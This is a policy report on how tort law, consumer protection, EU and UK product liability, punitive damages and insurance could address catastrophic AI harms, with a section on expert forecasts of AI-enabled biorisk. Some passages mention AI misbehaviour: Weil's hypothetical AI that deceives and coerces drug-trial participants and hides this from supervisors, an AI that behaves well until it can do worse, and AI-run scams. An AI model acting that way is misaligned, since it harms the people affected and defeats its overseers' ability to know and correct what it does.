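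In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, after the suicide of a teenage user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. That distinction could make the widow's case harder because, although the missing filter is a design flaw, her husband was in a sense killed by information.

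Calling the claim product liability also matters less than one might expect. Product liability has a reputation for being strict, but it mixes standards that vary from state to state. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, so the parties would again argue about the postponed filter and what it would have cost.

### Consumer protection

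The FTC can prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices before anyone is injured. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. If the developer had advertised that its model could not help with weapons, when its own tests showed that it could, the FTC could have acted before the attack. Otherwise, the FTC's authority fits this case poorly, because most of the people in the station were never the developer's customers. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed federal powers for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought the FTC might use its authority to track AI development but was unlikely to use it for licensing.

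Britain offers a small example of early action. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse there, the Competition and Markets Authority declared that consumer law applies fully to AI products, and Meta amended its terms to make them fairer (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). The regulator was concerned with misleading claims, contract terms and users' control over the agent, not with catastrophic risks such as nerve agents. Public authorities can also go to court, as California has done against OpenAI.

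### Criminal law and *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The attacker is guilty of murder, but the developer almost certainly isn't. To convict an accomplice, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person knew about the crime and meant to help commit it. The federal weapons statutes have a similar limit. One prohibits knowingly developing or possessing biological agents for use as weapons, and another prohibits knowingly assisting with chemical weapons. A company with millions of users knows that some of them are dangerous, but usually not which ones. Bullock and colleagues thought it unlikely that the government would use either statute to oversee AI models.

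The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about aiding and abetting. After a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and had done too little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongful act and that the companies had only offered the group the same services as everybody else.

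A developer would rely heavily on this decision. The widow could answer that a model that writes instructions for one man's purpose does more than a website that hosts his videos. The Court also left open the possibility that a supplier of unusually dangerous goods could be liable, citing a 1943 decision about a drug company that had mailed huge quantities of morphine to a doctor. But that company could see from the orders that something was wrong. The developer's case would be much closer to the drug company's if its monitoring system had flagged the man's account and an employee had decided to leave the account open.

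Rules based on knowledge favor companies that don't monitor their users, because those companies know less. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but such blindness is difficult to prove. Negligence avoids this problem because it also covers what the developer should have known, and *Taamneh* does not prevent the widow from suing for negligence.

### The case that the tools are already there

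Supporters of existing law can accept most of these difficulties. Their best argument is that the duty of care is general, so it applies to nerve agents, chatbots and the trick with the safety inspector even if no legislature foresaw them, whereas a statute that lists specific dangers covers only those. Courts also judge precautions after the event, with all the evidence in front of them, while regulators have to set rules in advance, with less expertise than the companies and under pressure from company lobbyists. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who favor regulation, count both points as advantages of tort law.

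The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (Society for Computers & Law, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Contract, negligence, product liability and defamation already give victims remedies, and judges can extend these by analogy, as they did for earlier technologies. Britain's data protection authority similarly told a parliamentary inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

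Voluntary standards can make the general duty more precise. American judges treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risk management framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency, may therefore have legal weight even though no statute requires anyone to follow it. A developer that ignored the framework would have to explain why to a jury. The standard can rise as practice improves, without a vote in Congress. Companies also have a reason to do more than the standard requires, because following it does not guarantee protection from lawsuits.

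This argument works well for ordinary accidents and fairly well for the dosing system, where a hospital has a contract, records and a vendor to sue. It works less well for the attack. The taskforce's statement covers people who did not set out to cause harm, including careless developers, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Voluntary standards help only if they are demanding, and if the companies write them, the companies partly set the test that juries will apply to them.

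### Where existing law stops

The widow was lucky to have the test results, because developers disclose little about how they test their models. A claimant who doesn't know which tests a company ran will struggle to show which others it should have run. American courts can order a company to hand over documents, but usually only after the claimant has presented a plausible case. Even with all the documents, experts may be unable to say why a model gave a particular answer or which training decision was responsible.

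Other victims would never get that far. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank password. When thousands of people each lose a little, few will find a lawsuit worth the trouble. Voters misled by a fake recording usually have no injury that tort law recognizes, since nobody has hurt them physically or damaged their property.

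Very large harms bring back the problem of the judgment-proof developer, since a company that could pay damages for the 300 deaths in the station could not pay for 300,000. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair to the defendant.

Lawsuits face further problems when harm crosses borders, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* shows with much smaller cases. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a bribery scandal. Had he sued, he would first have had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and whose law applied. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether they can also sue the American developer. A pandemic would raise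 these questions in nearly every country at once.

A legislature can fix some of these problems, for instance by shifting the burden of proof or letting victims sue together. Liability also begins with an injury, and that is much harder to fix. None of the four bodies of law requires a developer to tell the government that its model has failed a safety test. The developer may have to warn its customers about a known hazard, but in the railway example the customer was the attacker. The test results would have stayed in the company's files until the widow's lawyers asked for them, years after the deaths.

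### What a president could do without Congress

The federal government does have some powers to act earlier. Bullock and colleagues asked whether these would add up to full oversight of frontier AI, by which they meant tracking and licensing both advanced chips and the training of models, and licensing the models' release. They concluded that a complete regime would probably need new legislation, even if they counted far-fetched options such as a 1934 law that might let the president shut down computers in an emergency.

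The most useful power on their list was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI to require companies developing powerful models to report on their training runs, model weight security and safety test results. The Commerce Department was collecting this information by January 2024. The reporting requirement was very nearly the duty to disclose that existing law lacks. Critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction, an argument Bullock and colleagues found dubious. No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The act is also temporary, and its last renewal before the survey ran only to September 2025, so any reporting duty based on it depends on Congress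 as well as the president.

Export controls have a more secure legal basis, and they cover software and data as well as goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. A later administration could issue a similar one. But export controls would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model to customers in the United States.

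Emergency economic powers allow sanctions, mainly against foreign threats. The government can also attach safety conditions to federal contracts, but these bind only companies that want the work. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for an industry study.

Most of these powers still exist in law, and an administration that wanted to know about dangerous test results could probably find a way to ask for them. It could also stop asking at any time, as happened in 2025. In September 2026, Mondaq described the federal approach as voluntary testing under a June executive order.

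### The European Union's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the problem of proof by making manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Providers of AI systems have the same responsibility as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

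Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, expect the new rules to lead to more claims, largely because courts can now presume some of what victims used to have to prove. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court may presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

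If the station had been in Hamburg and the model new to the market, the widow's claim would have been easier to prove. Under the German act, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence once she has made her claim plausible, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses (A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026)). The court can also order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence they have.

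She might still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court would have to decide what they may expect of a chatbot that someone has deliberately deceived. The directive does not treat mere information as a product, so the developer could argue that her complaint was about the chatbot's answers rather than the software. Most countries that have published their rules, including Germany but not Finland, also keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This wouldn't help a developer whose own testers had found the problem, but it could protect one whose model turned out to have a truly unexpected skill.

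The directive also leaves out some harms and some models. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital or a city could not recover its own losses. The directive does not recognize a distorted election as a kind of damage. It also exempts free open-source software supplied non-commercially.

Each country needs a national law to implement the rules, and many governments were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 member states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on October 27. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia, but Lithuania's parliament had adopted its act in June. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability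 Directive* (2026), Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, five days before the deadline, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. At least four countries were ready, and many of the others probably were not.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue for negligence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Parts of the AI Act are not yet in force.

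Italy has acted alone with Decree 160, in force since September 30, 2026, which gives people harmed by AI systems a presumption of causation and lets them sue the liability insurer directly. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards on a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life (Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). Prosecutors can act before anyone dies, but only because legislators created a new offense for AI.

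### Britain's disagreement

Two months after the taskforce found English law largely adequate, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but nobody coordinates their work, and large developers can use their bargaining power to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The committee asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

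Its evidence was mostly about discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, so it offers little direct evidence about mass-casualty attacks. But it also found that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release, or block the release if the risk is unacceptable, and that limit applies to such attacks too. The taskforce had asked the narrower question of whether victims could sue afterwards. It is quite possible that victims can sue over a harm that nobody could have prevented.

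Product liability law may change. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. If a victim faced exceptional difficulty with evidence, the developer would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it (Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026)). The commission expects to report in late 2027. In its reply to the parliamentary committee, the government said only that it would keep the existing framework under review, and did not commit to an AI bill or a new regulator.

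## Whether liability and insurance can be repaired instead

A legislature that thought lawsuits deter too little, but didn't want a new regulator, could change liability law so that developers expect to pay for the risks they create. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a detailed way to do this. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to van der Merwe and colleagues, who saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived.

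Weil starts by comparing AI with climate change. A carbon tax works better than lawsuits because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. A tax on AI is hard to set because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is before its release, but when a model harms someone, there is often a specific company to sue. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

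### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

The proposal includes strict liability. Under negligence law, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. A court would likewise rarely ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to consider waiting for better safety tools or funding research into precautions that don't exist yet.

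This would help the widow from the railway station, but not enough. If she no longer has to prove a lack of care, she faces three steps instead of four, and her chance of winning rises from 24% to 34%. That is still below the 40% that the precaution requires.

Strict liability also does nothing about damages that exceed everything the developer owns. Weil proposes addressing these through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. He would use them to charge developers for harm that could have happened but didn't. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance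 of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Nobody could collect $1 trillion, but 0.2% of it is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

When several cases arise from the same danger, the punitive damages are divided among them. Suppose a developer creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year that victims could never recover, and ten similar but smaller cases reach the courts each year. Courts would then award $100 million in punitive damages in each case. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example is in roughly this position. With these damages, a $200 million precaution that halves the risk would save it about $500 million a year, so it would take the precaution.

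The full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also allows for how closely each case is related to the catastrophe:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of all the compensation the developer should expect to pay. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophe risk, and EA is its average over all the cases. EP is 1 if halving the plaintiff's kind of harm would also halve the catastrophe risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. With five cases of each kind, EA is 0.6, and each award is about $167 million in the first kind of case and $33 million in the second, instead of $100 million in both.

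### What the Constitution allows

American courts would probably not make such awards today. They generally require malice or recklessness, and a developer that took reasonable care has shown neither. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. The justices declined to set a fixed limit but wrote that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional.

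If each of the ten cases did $10 million of harm, an award of $100 million would be ten times the compensation, just outside that guideline. At nine times, the developer would pay $900 million a year, close enough to $1 billion to preserve most of the incentive. But the justices added that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as an equal amount, and they counted $1 million as substantial. At one to one, the developer would pay only $100 million a year in punitive damages. The award would no longer depend on the catastrophe risk, so reducing that risk would save the developer nothing unless it reduced the smaller harms too. In Weil's drug trial, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is 200 to 1, far above either limit.

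An older decision is more encouraging for Weil. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, a ratio of 526 to 1. Three justices reasoned that a court may consider the harm a scheme would have done if it had succeeded. They quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which closely resembles Weil's near miss. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the justices were thinking mostly of losses in the millions. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might have killed.

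In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil conceded that judges were unlikely to make such a large change. A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also satisfy the constitutional requirement that companies get fair notice. It is less clear how a statute would overcome the objection about people outside the case.

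### Near misses and juries

The proposal also depends on near misses. There don't need to be many, because the expectation of paying changes developers' behavior. But the fewer near misses developers expect, the larger each award must be. With one case every ten years instead of ten a year, the punitive damages in the example would be $10 billion. With one case a century, they would be $100 billion, which is twice what the developer owns, so the developer would again be judgment-proof.

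Weil admits that he doesn't know how common near misses will be. An AI system with limited abilities might run scams to build up resources and harm a few people before its developer shuts it down. A more capable one might behave well until it could do something much worse. The unauthorized cyberattacks of 2026 are some evidence that AI systems can go seriously wrong without causing a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because the police may stop an attacker before anyone is hurt, and then there is no victim who could sue.

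Developers might also prevent the small harms without making the catastrophe less likely. The formula partly discourages this by raising the damages per case as the number of cases falls. If a company cut its cases from ten a year to five and left the catastrophe risk unchanged, the damages in each remaining case would be $200 million instead of $100 million. The company could still avoid these damages by eliminating the small cases entirely, and it could try to avoid them by settling quietly before a jury heard about the larger danger.

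Someone then has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the expected harm across all the scenarios. The jury should use what the developer knew or should have known at release. Each side would bring experts. If one expert put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1% and another put it at 0.001%, N would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second.

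In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, doubts that this would work. Such punitive damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, Trout objects, small harms related to the catastrophe may be hard to find, and juries' estimates would vary wildly. The resulting signal to developers would be so noisy that they might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm.

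Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if the estimate is unstated. A regulator has to make that estimate before any system has failed, and must also work out which precautions to require. Random errors by juries matter less than they might seem to, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

This reply is weaker against duties to test and report, since a legislature can justify a cheap test by showing that the risk might be large. A jury needs a specific figure to set punitive damages, and a figure 100 times too low would reduce a $100 million award to $1 million.

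### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it found an affordable policy or had enough capital to cover the same amount itself. This requirement would constrain executives who sincerely believe the danger is negligible and would therefore ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. An insurer has reason to be more careful because it would have to pay if a disaster occurred.

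Weil calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation. An official has to decide how much cover each model needs and stop the release of models without it, so a legislature that required insurance would still have to create some kind of regulator.

Lower premiums can justify an expensive precaution only if the cover is large enough. Weil told Filan that insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion. A fair premium for that much cover against a 0.1% yearly risk is $10 million, so halving the risk would save the developer $5 million. The cover would have to exceed $400 billion before the saving justified spending $200 million on a precaution that halved the risk.

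Insurers have good reasons not to offer so much coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual criteria for an insurable risk, including random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium both sides can accept. Insurers also rely on customers not all having accidents at once, but Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that many applications may depend on a single model and fail together.

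Insurance policies in 2025 and 2026 differ in how they treat AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* distinguishes policies that expressly cover these losses, policies that exclude them, and older policies that don't mention AI but whose wording leaves insurers exposed. A company may therefore learn only after an accident whether it was covered. Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance policies typically exclude the kind of catastrophic risks this report considers.

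### The nuclear precedent

Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI. In the 1950s, American companies saw large profits in it but feared that claims from one accident could exceed everything they owned. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started.

The act makes the plant's operator responsible for the claims even when a supplier made the faulty part, so victims know whom to sue and insurers can concentrate their money on one policy. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove carelessness. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and the government is responsible for the rest. After a $100 billion accident, insurers and operators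 would therefore pay about $13.5 billion, and fully compensating victims would require the other $86.5 billion from the public.

The arrangement probably helped safety. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A second insurer, which the operators own jointly, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The Institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the two executives had ignored.

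But these companies also had a federal regulator throughout, and Trout counts the constant threat of its intervention among the reasons the industry policed itself so well. The nuclear record is therefore poor evidence that insurance could replace regulation, though it is good evidence for using the two together. The government's own charges did little for safety because they were set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

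Trout wants a version of the nuclear liability system for AI, with strict and exclusive liability for developers, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. The cap would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that setting it far above about $200 billion would make developers do less business rather than take more care.

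Weil rejects the cap, arguing that developers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. A nuclear regulator can require safe reactors because engineers know how to make them, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. In the earlier example, with a $200 billion cap, the precaution would lower the developer's premium by only $100 million, half of what the precaution costs. This matters in practice only if developers have such expensive precautions available. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and governments could dispute what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind needs.

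### The state as insurer of last resort

For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that the government provide insurance and charge developers for it. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. With a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion. If a precaution halved the chance and the fee fell to match, the developer would save $500 million, regardless of its assets or whether anyone sued.

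Setting the fee requires an estimate of the risks, and Trout doesn't trust the government to make it alone. An agency would survey experts every year, including the developers' own. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their answer and for a prediction of what others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 30% of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and the group had predicted that only 15% would, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, people who expect most of the others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too.

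Developers would want to give low estimates of the risk to keep their fees down. Trout would ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee and make sure that most respondents were independent. A developer could still gain by exaggerating the risk, because that would raise its competitors' fees.

Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A more basic difficulty is that, if the fee depended on little else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size. Trout finds much the same fault with the nuclear charges. To avoid it, the survey would also have to distinguish between developers' precautions.

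Part of the revenue would go to safety research, and public contributions would be larger for projects that several developers supported. If four companies each gave $1 million, the matching formula would bring the total to $16 million, while a single company giving $4 million would get no match. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the matching formula need more testing. The government could not pay after the worst disasters, so for those the scheme is in effect a tax on risk.

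### When insurers make people safer

Insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Trout asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this. They can help most when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, underestimate rare disasters or expect a government bailout. They can also help more when the victims are not the company's customers, because a company that injures its own customers loses business even without insurance. Whether insurers do help depends on the insurer, the policyholder, the risk and how insurers compete. Some have financed safety research and enforced safety codes. Others have set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to fill in checklists and hide information.

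Frontier AI fits the first part of this test well. Trout finds that developers are racing for market share and have too little reason to pay for safety research that competitors could copy. Many of these companies are young and overconfident, and one company's accident could ruin the reputation of all of them.

It does badly on the second part unless the government intervenes. Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that would lead to a single specialized insurer for a few large developers, ideally one they own together. This insurer would cover catastrophes and leave routine losses to the ordinary market. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only that developer. Competition would then not push prices too low, and developers would have a reason to watch each other because they would share losses. The proposal is plausible, but it relies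 heavily on the nuclear example. Trout's employer also sells AI insurance, although it did not pay for the research. Neither Trout nor Weil claims that liability and insurance can replace regulation entirely.

### What this would do for the three harms

These reforms suit the faulty dosing system best. The losses it causes are limited enough for insurers to cover, and strict liability would spare the patients' families from having to prove carelessness. An insurer might also demand regular comparisons of death rates before covering the vendor. Without them, nobody would file a claim, and the insurer would know no more about the problem than the doctors did.

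Repairing liability and insurance would help less with biological weapons. Terrorists won't have the money to pay damages, as Weil and colleagues point out, but high premiums could give the developer a reason to improve its filters. A plaintiff would still have to show that the model made a difference. Liability would also do little to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, since a company may be unable to keep out state hackers however much it owes. Weil thinks these cases may need direct rules and government help with security. He also suggests regulating openly released models directly, because publishing them could speed up a race between developers in ways no court would trace back to the publisher.

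Weil argues that tort law cannot address election interference at all. A misled voter has no injury that a court recognizes, so there is no case in which a court could award punitive damages. An insurer that never expects to pay such a claim has no reason to ask a developer what its model can do in an election.

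## Forecasts and risk models: how likely the harms are

To judge whether a rule is worth its cost, a legislature needs a yearly probability of disaster, but there have been no AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because even fifty years without an attack would be strong evidence only against a yearly chance above about 6%.

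Researchers who want a more precise figure can ask people for the probability directly, or break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Asking experts

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI models gained particular abilities or if companies and governments adopted particular safeguards.

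| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against tricks that get past a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

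In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, which started at 1.25%, so safeguards reduce the forecast risk by 0.85 percentage points. Readers of the abstract could easily calculate a reduction of 1.1 points instead, because 0.4% comes shortly after 1.5% there. Part of the 0.85-point reduction comes from checks on DNA orders, which a law about AI developers would not provide.

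### What 1.2 percentage points is worth

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, adds 1,200 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people. At about $10 million per life, the round figure for American safety rules that Jones uses, the added risk costs $12 billion a year. The 0.85 points that the safeguards remove are worth $8.5 billion a year, so by this calculation the whole package would be worth having if it cost less than that.

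The calculation counts only deaths, not illness, closed schools or lost income. It applies an American value to victims who could live anywhere. It also treats 100,000 deaths as the size of the epidemic, although the experts were estimating the chance of more deaths than that, and the worst epidemics could account for most of the average death toll.

That last omission matters most. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This rise is smaller than the expert survey's, yet it yields 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $100 billion. The difference comes from the size of the epidemic, since 12,000 expected deaths from a rise of 0.85 percentage points implies about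 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

### How the forecasters have done

Most experts in the 2025 survey thought AI would match the top team of virologists only after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the yearly risk at 1.5%. In the institute's next survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after AI had passed the virology test. The median forecast for 2028 was still only 0.3%, even though the definition of an outbreak now also included $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys questioned different groups, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But when people imagine a distant AI ability,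 they may also imagine that the world will be more dangerous by then than it turns out to be.

The same 77 people also predicted the result of a laboratory trial in which beginners attempted three basic tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. So although the forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would pass a test of expert knowledge, they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did.

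Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, and most forecasters expected newer ones to help more. If a repeat found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

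Superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, with a median of 16% for the AI group, while the virologists' median was 40%. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about who forecasts better. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risks than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85% (Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). In the 2025 survey, the two groups gave similar answers.

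No one can yet grade the forecasts of the outbreak itself, because a 2028 without one would be consistent with both a 0.3% and a 1.5% forecast. The forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians show. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Some of this was probably learning, and some may have been conformity.

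The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the whole range of risks from general-purpose AI. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the report's biological section, says that AI's relationship with biological research changed fundamentally within a year. That is a judgment about what AI can do, and the two surveys suggest that estimating the probability of an epidemic from it takes several more uncertain steps.

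### Breaking a disaster into steps

Nuclear engineers developed the main alternative to asking for the probability directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a criminal group tries to break into a company. It has a 40% chance of getting in. Once in, it has a 25% chance of installing working malware and, if that works, a 50% chance of stealing what it wants. The chance that it succeeds at all three steps is 40% × 25% × 50%, or 5%.

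A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backward to its possible causes. The group might get in through a deceptive email, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can give the wrong answer when the same factor affects several steps. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking, and an attacker using it must complete two steps. The chance of completing each step is 80% with a good model and 20% with a bad one. The average is 50% per step, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that the attack succeeds. The correct answer is 34%, the average of 64% for a good model and 4% for a bad one. A Bayesian network avoids this mistake by using a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain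 quantity to the things it depends on. In this example, arrows would run from the AI model's ability to both steps. When new evidence about that ability arrives, the analyst enters it once and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that the older methods can work for AI without major changes. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, because they know its parts and what each is for. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI model, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

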